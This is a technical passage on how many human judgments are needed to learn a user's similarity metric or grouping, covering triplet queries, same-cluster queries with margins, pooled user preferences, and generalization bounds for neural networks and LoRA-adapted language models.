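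Kernels can make this number very large. Twenty features have 210 products, counting squares. If the user's judgments depend on all of them, the squared dimension is 44,100. A second theorem, which limits the sum of the eigenvalues of LᵀL, replaces the squared dimension with (B²λ)², ignoring logarithms and ε. If only five products matter, this factor is 25 when B is 1. But if all 210 products are about 1 in size, B² is about 210 and the factor is about 1.1 million. The smaller figure is realistic only if the irrelevant products add little to the length of the lists.

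Tatli and colleagues used simulations with a Gaussian kernel and error-free answers to test how the number of triplets needed depends on rank. They generated a true map of known rank, fitted another map to triplet answers derived from it, and tested the fitted map on new triplets. Reaching 70 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 per cent, took about 1,000 triplets at rank 2 and about 5,000 at rank 10.

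These numbers are far below the bound. With s = B = 1 and λ = 2, the formula requires about 1.3 million triplets for an excess loss of 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. Five times the rank also took only about five times as many triplets, whereas the squared reading implies 25 times as many. This growth is closer to that of the product d1d2, but two ranks and a handful of sample sizes aren't enough to establish a rate.

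In another simulation, the items lay on a spiral, and the true distance between two items was the length of the curve between them. Gaussian, polynomial and Laplacian kernels all predicted the answers better than a linear map. More triplets would not remove the linear map's disadvantage, because two items on neighbouring turns are close in the plane but far apart along the curve.

The researchers also used about 190,000 human judgments of 100 food photographs, and kept 20 of the photographs out of training. The Gaussian kernel again did best. But they drew the test triplets from all 100 photographs, so if the triplets were spread evenly, only about half included a photograph kept out of training.

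High accuracy on triplets doesn't guarantee the right grouping. In the earlier example, k-means split the user's large group even though the learned distance is correct on every triplet that compares a request from the anchor's own group with one from the other group. A learner that needs a grouping therefore has to check the output of k-means against the user's groups, as TERM does, even if it learned its distance from triplets.

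## Choosing the questions and pooling several users

In the results so far, the user judges a random sample. A learner that chooses its own questions can sometimes manage with far fewer answers. For the earlier class of length thresholds, 37 random judgments were enough for an error of at most 0.1 if some threshold fits the user perfectly. The learner could instead draw 37 requests, sort them by length and ask about the middle one. The answer determines the group of every request on one side of it. Repeating this with the remaining requests (binary search) finds the boundary after at most six answers. For an error of at most 0.01, binary search reduces the number of judgments from 369 to at most nine.

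### Questions about pairs, without a distance

Most research on chosen questions uses same-cluster queries, which ask whether two items belong in the same group. A learner with no features or distances can keep one member of each group found so far and compare every new item with each of them. This takes at most nk questions for n items and k groups, or 100,000 questions for 10,000 requests and ten groups. *Learning Partitions with Optimal Query and Round Complexities* (Black, Mazumdar and Saha, 2025) explains that no such learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

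This method needs each answer before it can choose the next question. A learner that must send all its questions at once has to ask about essentially every pair, here 50 million. To see why, suppose all but two of the requests belong to one group. Only a direct question about those two can show whether they form one group or two, and there is no way to identify them in advance.

A few rounds of questions are much better than one. Black and colleagues prove that with a fixed number of rounds R, the number of questions grows like

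n^(1 + 1/(2^R − 1)) × k^(1 − 1/(2^R − 1)).

If we ignore constants, two rounds take about a million questions in our example, and three take about 270,000. The lower bound applies only to learners that make no random choices. *Randomized Algorithms for Learning Partitions with Near Optimal Query Complexity* (2026) studies randomized learners and also assumes that every answer is correct.

None of this reduces the number of placements below the 10,000 needed to sort the whole file. As with triplets, the learner can need fewer only if it has features or a distance.

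### Finding a group's centre and radius

Ashtiani, Kushagra and Ben-David (2016), in *Clustering with Same-Cluster Queries*, assume that the items already have a suitable distance, so their learner doesn't fit a representation. They also assume that the user's groups are well separated. A grouping has margin γ > 1 if, for every group with average μ, every member x and every outsider y,

γ‖x − μ‖ < ‖y − μ‖.

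If γ = 1.5 and a group's farthest member is 10 from the centre, every outsider must be more than 15 away.

The grouping can differ from the one k-means would choose. For our four requests at (1, 0), (9, 0), (1, 4) and (9, 4), k-means groups by length, but the grouping by payment also has a margin. Its centres are (5, 0) and (5, 4). Each request is 4 from its own centre, and requests from the other group are about 5.7 from that centre, so the condition holds for γ = 1.4. A learner that asks questions can therefore find this grouping without re-weighting the features.

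The algorithm finds one group at a time.

1. Draw items at random and find the group of each by comparing it with one known member of every group seen so far. Continue until some group has more than η sampled members.
2. Average those members to estimate the group's centre.
3. Arrange all the remaining items by their distance from this estimate.
4. Use binary search to find where the group ends, asking at each step whether an item belongs with a known member.
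5. Remove the group and repeat with the items that are left.

Binary search works only if all the members come before all the outsiders in step 3. Let r be the distance from the true centre to the farthest member, and suppose the estimated centre is off by at most εr. Members are then at most (1 + ε)r from the estimated centre, and outsiders are more than (γ − ε)r away. The order is correct if ε is at most (γ − 1)/2, so a smaller margin requires a more accurate centre and more sampled members.

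With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm recovers every group exactly, using a number of same-group questions of order

k log n + k² (log k + log(1/δ)) / (γ − 1)⁴.

The first term comes from the k binary searches, and the second comes from comparing each sampled item with up to k known members.

The published proof undercounts the items drawn in each round. The algorithm draws kη + 1 items, to ensure that some group has more than η, but the proof counts only η + 1. For the algorithm as written, the second term of the count needs another factor of k. The stated count is still correct if the program keeps its answers from earlier rounds, because it then needs at most η + 1 sampled members per group over the whole run.

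The fourth power is also avoidable. Kim and Ghosh (2017), in *Semi-Supervised Active Clustering with Weak Oracles*, reduce it to a square, but their bound includes the logarithm of the number of features. McDiarmid's inequality, a generalisation of Hoeffding's, gives the square without that logarithm. It shows that

η = 4(1 + √(2 ln(k/δ)))² / (γ − 1)²

sampled members per group are enough. The table compares the two counts for 10,000 requests, ten groups and δ = 0.05.

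| Margin γ | Published formula, without constants | Sampled members per group (McDiarmid) | Same-group questions, with constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 660 | 73 | 7,400 |
| 1.5 | 8,600 | 290 | 29,000 |
| 1.2 | 331,000 | 1,811 | 181,000 |
| 1.1 | 5.3 million | 7,243 | 724,000 |

Below a margin of about 1.27, both formulas give more than the 100,000 questions that the learner could ask without using any distance. At γ = 2 the method takes much less work. If the staff place the sampled requests in groups directly, they make about 730 placements and answer 140 further questions. But a margin of 2 is a strong assumption, since every outsider must be more than twice as far from the centre as the farthest member.

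Ashtiani and colleagues mainly wanted to save computation. They prove that finding the best k-means grouping can remain NP-hard even when it has a margin of about 1.84, if the number of groups grows with the size of the file. With the user's answers, a program can find the grouping quickly. A number of answers proportional to log n is not enough, because a program could quickly try every combination of so few yes/no answers without asking the user.

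### Groups stretched in unknown directions

The margin can disappear if the features have the wrong weights. Suppose the file also contains a request at (5, 4), with 50 words and four mentions of a payment. It is 4 from the centre of the group with no mentions of a payment, no farther than that group's own members. Dividing length by four restores the margin, because members are then 1 from the centre and outsiders are at least 4 away. But the learner isn't given the right weights, and different groups may need different ones.

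*Exact Recovery of Mangled Clusters with Same-Cluster Queries* (Bressan, Lattanzi and colleagues, 2020) allows each group to have its own unknown linear map and its own centre, which need not be the group's average. After a group's map is applied, the squared distance from the centre to any point outside the group must be more than 1 + γ times that of any member. A margin of 2 in the earlier definition corresponds to γ = 3 in this one. In the original features, each group lies inside an ellipsoid instead of a ball.

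Binary search no longer works because the learner has no known distance for arranging the items. The RECUR algorithm instead draws random items until one group has on the order of d1² ln k sampled members, where d1 is the number of features. It then computes the smallest ellipsoid that contains them. With reasonable probability, this ellipsoid covers at least half of the group, but it may also contain outsiders. RECUR therefore cuts it into boxes so small that, because of the margin, no box can hold both members and outsiders. One question per box is then enough to identify all the members inside the ellipsoid. RECUR removes these members and repeats the process until no items remain, which takes on the order of k ln n rounds.

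For a fixed number of features and a fixed margin, the number of questions is of order k³ ln k ln n. The difficulty is the number of boxes, which grows roughly like

((d1/γ) ln(d1/γ))^d1.

For γ = 1 and ten features, this is about 42 trillion, even without constants. If every group lies in a flat space of fewer dimensions, that smaller number of dimensions replaces d1 in the formula.

In the worst case, the number of questions needed for exact recovery grows exponentially with the number of features. Bressan and colleagues construct files in which any item could be the only member of its group, because for each item some linear map separates it from all the others with the required margin. Answers about other items don't help to find the lone item, so the learner has to ask about a constant fraction of the file, and the file can be exponentially large in the number of features.

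If a learner is allowed to misplace a few requests, it can ignore a single odd one. *On Margin-Based Cluster Recovery with Oracle Queries* (Bressan, Lattanzi and colleagues, 2021) notes that the VC dimension of ellipsoids is of order d1². If ellipsoids separate the groups perfectly, a random sample of order kd1²/ε placements is therefore enough for an error of ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. With five groups, ten features and ε = 0.1, that is 5,000 placements, ignoring constant factors. The service centre would save much more work by tolerating a small error than by insisting on exact recovery.

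In the 2020 experiments, RECUR needed far fewer questions than its bound. The experiments used 100,000 artificial items with two, four, six or eight features, divided into five equal groups, with each group stretched tenfold in a random direction. RECUR recovered every group exactly. It reached an error of 5 per cent with fewer than 15,000 questions, while the 2016 algorithm misplaced between 20 and 40 per cent of the items. The tested version of RECUR used a shortcut that added nearby items to the sample without asking about them. All the answers came from the true groups, so none were wrong.

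The 2021 method allows groups of any convex shape. It samples members of one group, takes the smallest convex shape that contains them, and enlarges it by a factor of 1 + γ around its approximate centre of mass. The margin, now a fraction γ of the group's diameter, keeps outsiders out of the enlarged shape, so the learner doesn't need to cut it into boxes. The number of placements is of order

k² d1⁵ (1 + 1/γ)^d1 log(1 + 1/γ) log n.

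An ellipsoid margin of 1 guarantees a margin of at least 1/3 in this sense. For ten features, the factor that depends on the features and the margin therefore falls from about 42 trillion to about 150 billion. The guarantee is still useless for a file of ordinary size.

### Why random sampling can need so many more judgments

As we saw earlier, a linear map needs on the order of d1/ε² random judgments in the worst case. This is consistent with recovering every group exactly from a number of questions that grows like log n, because the worst case involves a user who puts identical requests in different piles. That leaves no margin, so the recovery results don't apply, and the learner would still need many judgments on each kind of request even if it chose the questions.

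With a margin and correct answers, the learner can infer many placements from one answer, and if it chooses the questions, it can avoid asking for placements it can already infer. The 2021 paper explains how this also helps with new items. The learner collects a number of unsorted items proportional to 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors, recovers their groups exactly, and fits a rule to the grouped items. The number of judgments then grows only like log(1/ε), as it did for thresholds.

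All of these algorithms also have to be told the margin. If the designer gives RECUR a margin larger than the true one, it may return a wrong grouping without any warning. (The experiments did exactly this, using 10 instead of 1, and the groups still came out right.)

### Wrong and uncertain answers

Binary search is sensitive to wrong answers. If each answer has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, a search of 14 questions includes at least one error about half the time, and the chance that ten such searches are all free of errors is less than one in a thousand. The search also concentrates its questions near the border of the group, where people are likely to be least certain.

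If a person's errors vary from one occasion to the next, the learner can repeat each question and take the majority answer. Asking each question seven times reduces the chance of an error anywhere in the ten searches to about 3 per cent. *Error-Tolerant Exact Query Learning of Finite Set Partitions with Same-Cluster Oracle* (2023) studies errors that vary in this way.

Repetition is useless if the person has misunderstood a request and gives the same wrong answer every time. In that case the learner can compare the request with several members of a group and take the majority answer, as *Learning to Cluster via Same-Cluster Queries* (2021) does. Without a distance, *Clustering with Noisy Queries* (2017) gives an algorithm that uses on the order of

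nk log n / (1 − 2p)²

questions when each answer is wrong with probability p. For 10,000 requests, ten groups and p = 0.1, that is about 1.4 million questions before constants, compared with 100,000 when every answer is correct.

The guarantee covers only groups with at least on the order of log n members. *Clustering Via Crowdsourcing* (2016) shows that even asking every question may not reliably distinguish between groupings that contain very small groups. The two isolated requests from earlier are an example, because only one answer bears on whether they belong together, and it is wrong with probability p. A program can still find the large groups when there are many tiny ones. *Recovering Unbalanced Communities in the Stochastic Block Model* (2022) gives an efficient algorithm that recovers all groups larger than about √n log n, ignoring constants and the error rate.

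Kim and Ghosh let the user answer "not sure". With k groups, placing one item can take k − 1 definite answers, so if the user gives a definite answer with probability q, the number of sampled items in their bound grows by a factor of about 1/q^(k−1). For ten groups and q = 0.9, that factor is 2.6. They also consider a user who is unsure when two items from different groups look alike, such as a Siberian husky and a wolf. In that case, they compare each doubtful item with a member close to the group's centre. They tested the random "not sure" answers, but only on artificial data.

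### Sharing the cost of a metric

The judgments can also come from several people. *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) assumes that U users perceive similarity in the same way but like different things. Each user has an ideal point, meaning the features of an imaginary favourite item, and prefers whichever of two items is closer to it. The question "do you prefer x or y?" is therefore a triplet question with an unknown anchor. *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (Xu and Davenport, 2020) studied the same model for a single user.

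Let M be the matrix WᵀW in the users' shared Mahalanobis distance, and let z be one user's ideal point. The user's squared distance to x minus the squared distance to y is

xᵀMx − yᵀMy + v·(x − y), where v = −2Mz.

If users could report this difference exactly, every answer would be a linear equation in M and v. The matrix has d1(d1 + 1)/2 separate entries, and each user adds d1 more unknowns. On average, each user must therefore give at least

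d1 + (d1 + 1)d1/(2U)

answers, and Canal and colleagues describe a set of questions that achieves this. With 20 features, one user alone would need to give 230 answers, but 100 users need only about 22 each. Of these, 20 are for the user's own ideal point, so the metric costs each person almost nothing. The questions have to involve at least 231 different items.

Real answers only indicate which item the user prefers, and some are wrong. Canal and colleagues bound the excess loss of a model fitted to such answers. Under their bound, the number of answers per user needed to keep the excess loss below ε grows like (d1 + d1²/U)/ε², ignoring logarithms, where d1 is the number of features and U is the number of users. With 20 features and ε = 0.1, this gives 42,000 answers for a single user and 2,400 for each of 100 users.

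If M depends on only d2 independent directions, the number of answers needed per user falls further, to the order of (d2 + d1d2/U)/ε². For 20 features, two directions and 400 users, this gives 210 answers each, compared with 2,100 for an unrestricted matrix. The proof assumes that items and ideal points are randomly scattered and that the number of users is of order d1², which is 400 for 20 features but about 590,000 for 768. Canal and colleagues believe that on the order of d1 users would be enough.

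### Users who answer only a few questions

Adding users doesn't always make up for short questionnaires. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, prove that if each user answers at most d1 questions about items in general position, we can learn nothing about an unrestricted M from the answers, even with infinitely many users. Each user's ideal point has d1 adjustable coordinates, so whatever metric we assume, we can place the point to explain all of that user's answers. Each new user therefore adds at least as many unknowns as equations. The low-rank result is consistent with this because the low-rank assumption excludes most of the alternative metrics in advance.

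The metric becomes learnable again if the items fall into categories that each vary in only a few directions. Within a category that varies in r directions, r + 1 exact answers per user suffice if there are enough users. The learner finds the metric within each category, then combines the results by solving linear equations. With ten features, this requires at least 55 categories if each varies in only one direction.

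Wang and colleagues tested this on artificial data with ten features, 80 such categories and noisy yes/no answers. With enough users, even two answers each gave a good estimate of the metric. The method also worked when items fit their categories only approximately, but it can fail as the items scatter more widely.

### When users do not share a metric

Pooling can mislead if people judge similarity differently. Suppose half the staff consider the request at (1, 0) more like the one at (9, 0), because neither mentions a payment, and the other half consider it more like the one at (1, 4), because both are short. Any single metric gets half of these answers wrong, and collecting more answers doesn't reduce this error. The fitted metric may not represent anyone's view.

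Canal and colleagues compared shared and separate metrics on an existing data set in which 48 people had compared every pair of 37 colours, described by lightness and two colour scales. A shared metric predicted new answers slightly better when the learner used fewer than 20 pairs per person, but separate metrics did better with many more pairs. Because there were only three features, a separate metric could be learned from relatively few answers. With hundreds of features, it would need more answers than most people would give.

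The experiment also provides a reason not to substitute preferences for similarity judgments. The colour scales were designed so that ordinary distance matches perceived difference, but the learned metric, which depended mostly on lightness, predicted preferences much better than ordinary distance did. A metric fitted to what customers like might therefore group requests or products differently from one fitted to what they find similar.

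One possible remedy is dividing the users into subgroups and learning a metric for each, as in a study that Tatli and colleagues describe. But the learner first has to find out which users belong in the same subgroup, and the result of Wang and colleagues implies that this can be impossible with short preference questionnaires. If every metric fits a user's few answers, those answers can't show that two users have different metrics, or that one person has switched between metrics as the context changed.

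## Why the count breaks down for large neural networks

The representations so far have mostly been linear maps of recorded features. Today the service centre would more likely start from a large neural network already trained on a vast amount of text. A network passes each item through a series of layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to each. The numbers that define these sums are called the network's weights, and large networks have billions of them.

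### Three ways to fit a network to a user

Llama-2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, is a small language model by today's standards. It has 32 layers and represents text internally as lists of 4,096 numbers. The centre can fit it to the user's judgments in three ways.

The simplest approach is to leave the network unchanged and fit a linear map to the 4,096 numbers it produces for each request, which are called frozen features. For ten groups, the direct count from earlier gives k(d1 + 1) = 40,970 adjustable numbers.

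Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes the network itself, but restricts how each weight matrix can change. It adds the product of a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 matrix to each selected 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, and training adjusts only the two thin matrices. This leaves 131,072 adjustable numbers per selected matrix instead of 16.8 million. Adapting two matrices in every layer brings the total to 8.4 million, according to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026).

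The centre can also retrain the whole network, which has 6.7 billion weights.

| What the learner fits | Adjustable numbers | Layers | Judgments for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map on frozen features | 40,970 | 1 | 4.1 million |
| Rank-16 update | 8.4 million | 32 | 27 billion |
| Whole network | 6.7 billion | 32 | 21 trillion |

The last column leaves out constants and logarithms. For the two larger options it relies on Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*. They study networks whose nonlinear function consists of straight pieces, such as the popular ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With W weights in L layers, the largest possible VC dimension is between

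c · WL log(W/L) and C · WL log W,

where c and C are constants. The pseudo-dimension of such a network is the same, so we can use it in Ashtiani and Ben-David's formula. The proof of the upper bound counts regions in the space of adjustable numbers, as Warren's theorem does, so it also works if most of the weights are constants, as in a low-rank update.

### Why capacity can exceed the number of weights

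A single weight can store many labels, because it can have many digits. Bartlett and colleagues use this to prove their lower bound. Suppose there are n weights, each a binary fraction with m digits, and each item is a pair (j, i). The first layer selects weight j, and the later layers read its digits in order and output digit i. Since we can choose every digit freely, the network can give the mn items any labels. By their formula, a network with 13,202 weights in 503 layers can give a million items any labels.

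Depth matters here because the network needs several layers to read each digit. More generally, weights near the input add more to the upper bound than weights near the output because their effects pass through more layers. This is one reason a map fitted on top of a frozen network has much lower capacity than the network itself.

Llama-2 isn't piecewise linear, so the last two rows of the table only indicate the scale. A cruder count, which does apply to the model itself, uses the formula for a finite list. With 16 bits for each of the model's 6.7 billion weights, the formula requires about 15 trillion judgments for an excess error of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, even if the groups have names.

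With the service centre's 300 judgments, the same formula gives an upper bound on the excess error of about 2.2 million percentage points. If eight billion people each sorted 100 requests, the bound would still be 43 percentage points.

### What a vacuous bound means

A bound is vacuous if it guarantees only something trivial, such as an error of at most 100 per cent. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes the vacuous bounds for language models mainly to their very large number of parameters. But freezing the features doesn't solve the problem at this sample size. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound for the linear map falls below 100 per cent only after about 41,000 judgments.

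An upper bound gives a number of judgments that is always enough, but far fewer may be enough for a particular user. A vacuous bound therefore doesn't predict that the learner will fail. The bound has to hold for the worst possible file, the worst possible grouping, and the worst of all the networks that fit the sample equally well, whereas training tends to produce networks of a particular kind.

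The capacity implies that some learning problems are hopeless, because the labels on half of a shattered set may not determine the rest. In the digit-reading network, those labels are arbitrary digits unrelated to the items. But a user who separates billing questions from delivery questions is following the content of the requests, which a language model already represents to some extent, and the VC dimension does not account for this.

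### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this gap by training several standard image networks on data in which they had replaced the true labels with random ones. The networks fitted these labels easily but did no better than chance on new images.

The experiment changed only the labels, so neither the architecture, the number of weights nor the training method can explain on its own why networks trained on the true labels do well on new images. Zhang and colleagues also found that explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, could improve accuracy on new images but was neither necessary nor sufficient for good accuracy.

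A network does not have to be very large to memorise labels. According to Zhang and colleagues, cited by Alon and colleagues, a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n items with d features. For 10,000 requests with 4,096 features each, that is 24,096 weights.

*Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that had perfectly memorised the same random labels still differed substantially on unseen inputs. So when a learner fits a whole network to a user's sorted sample, a perfect fit is weak evidence that the rest of the file is in the right groups.

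### Is uniform convergence the wrong tool?

One response to Zhang and colleagues was to count only the networks that training produces. Researchers derived bounds that depend on the size of the trained weights, or on how far training moved them, instead of on how many weights there are.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested this approach on five-layer networks that recognise handwritten digits in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. They varied the number of training examples m and trained each network until it classified 99 per cent of them correctly by a fixed margin. The test error fell roughly like 1/m^0.43, while two well-known bounds grew at least like m^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore reduced the error by about 63 per cent but made the bounds almost five times as large. The bounds grew because the weights moved further from their starting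 values when there were more examples to fit. The problem was less severe when each training step used a larger batch of examples.

They also proved that the difficulty goes beyond these bounds. In their simplest example, adapted here with simplified numbers, each request has one useful feature and thousands of irrelevant ones, whose random values are as likely to be positive as negative. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error on the sample. It learns the useful feature but also memorises the irrelevant values of the sampled requests.

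Suppose that for a sampled request, the useful feature adds 1 to the score for the correct pile and the memorised values add 3. A new request has different irrelevant features, so the memorised values add almost nothing to its score. The score is then about 1, so the classifier still chooses the correct pile.

If we reverse the sign of every irrelevant value in the sample, the memorised values subtract 3 instead of adding it, and the classifier gets every request wrong. The reversed sample was just as likely as the original. So for almost any sample, gradient descent on the reversed version could have produced a classifier that is nearly perfect on new requests but wrong on every request in the original sample. Uniform convergence therefore fails, even if we keep only classifiers that gradient descent can produce and that have a tiny true error.

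This resembles the earlier example of maps f_T that swap a few requests between groups. In that example, the failure of uniform convergence could mislead the learner, because a poor map fit the sample perfectly. Here a good classifier does very badly on the sample, so a learner that minimises sample error would never choose it. The failure prevents a proof by uniform convergence but does not harm the learner.

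Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), also limits the result by noting that uniform convergence might still work if training includes explicit regularisation. The result doesn't contradict the theory of PAC learning either. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that a class has to satisfy uniform convergence to be learnable in general, but this doesn't mean that uniform convergence can explain why one algorithm does well on one kind of data, which is the question that matters for a user's grouping.

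### Counting bits instead of weights

A more constructive reply is to give up on the original network and prove something about a compressed one. Before seeing any judgments, the designer chooses a code that describes each possible network by a string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. The sum of 2^(−b) over all the networks, where b is the length of a network's string, is then at most 1. We can therefore give each network a share 2^(−b) of the permitted failure probability δ. With Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, this yields, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every network f at once,

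T(f) ≤ S(f) + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

The number of weights no longer appears in the bound. A network with a short description gets a good guarantee, however many networks the class contains. PAC-Bayes bounds generalise this by replacing the code that describes the networks with a prior, which can be any probability distribution over the networks that the designer fixes in advance.

With 300 judgments, the formula allows a description of only 4 bits if the gap between true and sample error must be at most 0.1. That is enough to choose among 16 networks. A gap of 0.2 allows 30 bits, but if the user makes ten unnamed piles, matching them with the network's groups takes 22 of those bits.

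These bounds apply only to the compressed network, so they don't contradict Nagarajan and Kolter's finding that PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly vacuous in their examples.

### Bounds for language models, 2023 to 2026

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), by Lotfi and colleagues, gave the first such bounds for language models, with up to about 800 million weights. The bounds applied to compressed versions of the models, which produced ungrammatical text. A follow-up, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), extended the bounds to models with up to 70 billion weights. It counted each token (a word or part of a word), rather than each document, as a data point, which made the sample far larger. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), by Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, derived bounds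 that tighten as models grow, provided the training data grow in proportion.

All three concern how well a model predicts text, a task with plentiful data. A user's judgments are much scarcer, so the bounds for adapting an existing model are more relevant here.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) adapted a model with 4 billion weights to tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The bound doesn't depend on how the final model was found, so they first trained a large LoRA update without limiting its length, then trained a tiny update to imitate the result. The tiny version kept 84 to 97 per cent of the large one's accuracy, and the guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 percentage points of the tiny version's actual accuracy. A standard LoRA update gave only vacuous bounds for this model.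 Each task had at least 430,000 training examples.

Guarantees are also possible with far fewer labels. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) adapted five models that judge whether an AI system's answer is safe. Their most compact update has as few as one adjustable number per layer. For a model with 32 layers, this update takes 80 bits to store, with 2 bits for each number and 16 for a scale, plus a few more bits for settings.

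With 792 labelled examples, the compact updates had guaranteed upper limits on error of 36 to 40 per cent and actual test error rates of 14 to 20 per cent. Standard LoRA had a lower test error, 9 to 11 per cent, but no useful guarantee.

More data did not give standard LoRA a useful guarantee. On a data set with about 300,000 labels, describing its updates took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. Even at 0.8 million bits, the formula above allows a gap of 96 percentage points. The compact updates had guaranteed error rates of 17 to 23 per cent on the same data. Across all the experiments, the guarantee depended much more on the length of the update's description than on the size of the underlying model.

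*The Deterministic Horizon* concludes instead that standard LoRA gives non-vacuous bounds for models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Its bound grows like √(q/N), where q is the number of adjustable numbers and N is the number of data points. Ignoring constants, if q is 8.4 million, N has to exceed 8.4 million for the bound to be non-vacuous. The argument may be useful when every token counts as a data point, but a user who places a request in a group supplies only one label.

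Another option is to leave the weights alone and change only the prompt, the written instructions the model receives. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 300 bits to describe if every combination is equally likely, which bounds the gap at 59 percentage points with 300 judgments. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* obtains better bounds by using a prior that favours natural-sounding prompts, which gives them shorter descriptions.

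It is uncertain how far these results carry over to a personal notion of similarity, because the models in the safety experiments were already good at judging safety and needed only a tiny correction. A user with an unusual way of sorting requests may require a larger change. By the simple formula, even an 80-bit update has a gap of 31 percentage points with 300 judgments, or 35 if the learner also has to match ten unnamed piles.

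### What frozen features save

The 6.7 billion weights of a frozen network add nothing to any of these counts, because the union bound covers only the candidates that the judgments are used to choose among. Everyone using the same frozen network starts from the same features. Lamb and colleagues therefore leave the original model out of the description length. The counts hold even if the network was trained on the unsorted requests, since these contain no information about the user's grouping.

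If the designer uses the judgments to choose the network, a choice among K options adds log₂ K bits to the description, or ln K to the logarithm in the union bound. With five networks of 32 layers each, the designer can take the features from any of 160 layers, which adds about 7 bits. This is negligible compared with the capacity of a linear map with 40,970 adjustable numbers.

If the designer doesn't fit a map, the judgments are needed only to choose among the 160 options. With 300 requests sorted into ten groups, the best-fitting option has an excess error of at most 24 percentage points if the groups are named and 40 if they are unnamed, with 95 per cent confidence. These guarantees hold only if the count of options includes every one the designer tried, even those discarded early because they fitted the user's groups badly.

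Freezing the network also has a drawback, because no linear map can restore information missing from the features. 4,096 features are still a lot for a small sample, although limiting the norm of the map, as Shen and Tatli and colleagues do for triplets, can reduce the number of judgments needed.

### Experiments with networks and triplets

Alon and colleagues argue that PAC bounds can describe deep learning well if we count outputs instead of weights. A network with d outputs gives each of n items a position in d dimensions. No matter how many weights it has, it can't produce more patterns of triplet answers than we could by placing the items freely. The earlier limits in terms of n and d therefore apply to networks of any size, but only for a fixed collection of items.

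To test this, they trained ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers, from scratch on up to 10,000 triplets. In each triplet, two images came from the same category and one from a different category. Because these triplets clearly separate near images from far ones, the margin theorem predicts that the number of outputs does not matter. The gap between training and test error was almost the same for different numbers of outputs, as predicted.

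A further experiment used triplets drawn at random from 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images, with the distances in an already trained ResNet-18 as the correct answers. With up to 100,000 training triplets, the predicted and measured gaps changed in similar ways and were within a factor of two of each other.

This agreement is weaker evidence for the bound than it appears, because the researchers compared their measurements with a formula that is 320 times too small. They took the required number of triplets to be m = 320n/ε², which gives ε = √(320n/m), but they used √(n/(320m)). For 50,000 images and 10,000 triplets, their formula predicts a gap of 12.5 percentage points, while the correct one predicts 4,000. The experiments therefore support the predicted scaling of the gap with n and m, but the bound is vacuous at these sample sizes.

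Arvanitakis and colleagues tested frozen features by fitting a linear map with 16, 64 or 256 outputs to the 512 features that a trained ResNet-18 produces for each image. They used up to 5,000 images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, and trained the map on 300 to 100,000 triplets. In the main experiment, the far image in each triplet was more than 20 per cent farther from the reference image than the near one was.

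The error on new triplets hardly changed with the number of outputs, even though the maps ranged from 8,192 to 131,072 entries. With smaller margins and many triplets, the map with 16 outputs did slightly worse, because so few dimensions can't reproduce all the distances. The errors were well below those in a comparable experiment where the learner had to position artificial items without features. Arvanitakis and colleagues attribute this to the linear map, whose number of entries doesn't grow with the number of items.

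The correct answers to the triplets in this experiment came from ordinary distances computed from the same 512 features that the learner received, not from human judgments. The learner therefore only had to preserve similarities already present in the features. With 256 outputs, even a random linear map would get nearly all of these triplets right. The experiment can't be used to estimate how many judgments the learner would need if a person cared about something the features barely record.

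### Checking a finished model

Measuring how well one model works takes far fewer judgments than guaranteeing in advance that training will succeed. Suppose the centre has finished fitting its model and has decided which of the model's groups corresponds to which of the user's piles. The user then sorts some fresh requests, drawn at random from those not yet sorted. The model can't have adapted to these judgments, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it as a single fixed candidate:

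m ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.1²) ≈ 184.4.

With 185 judgments, the measured error is within 10 percentage points of the model's error on the unsorted requests, with 95 per cent confidence. The number of judgments is the same for a linear map and a network with 6.7 billion weights. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about language models, where the penalty for description length disappears if the choice of model doesn't depend on the new data.

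A centre that can collect 300 judgments could therefore use 115 to fit a model and 185 to check it, provided the matching is fixed beforehand. If the centre also used the new judgments to match ten unnamed groups, it would need 940.

The fresh judgments also lose their value if the staff keep adjusting the model until it does well on them. The centre can allow for a limited number of attempts by collecting more judgments. It needs 300 judgments instead of 185 to check ten finished models on the same set and choose the best.

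In Lamb and colleagues' comparison on the set of 792 labels, setting aside about 10 per cent (about 80 labels) to check the model was enough to give a tighter guarantee than the compression bound. They still object that judgments set aside for checking can't help to train the model, and that the result of the check doesn't explain why a model works.

A check measures the model's error but doesn't show how much of it is excess error. If the model misplaces 30 per cent of the fresh requests, the centre knows that the model works poorly, but not whether another map, another network or more judgments would improve it.

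## What experiments with human similarity judgments have found

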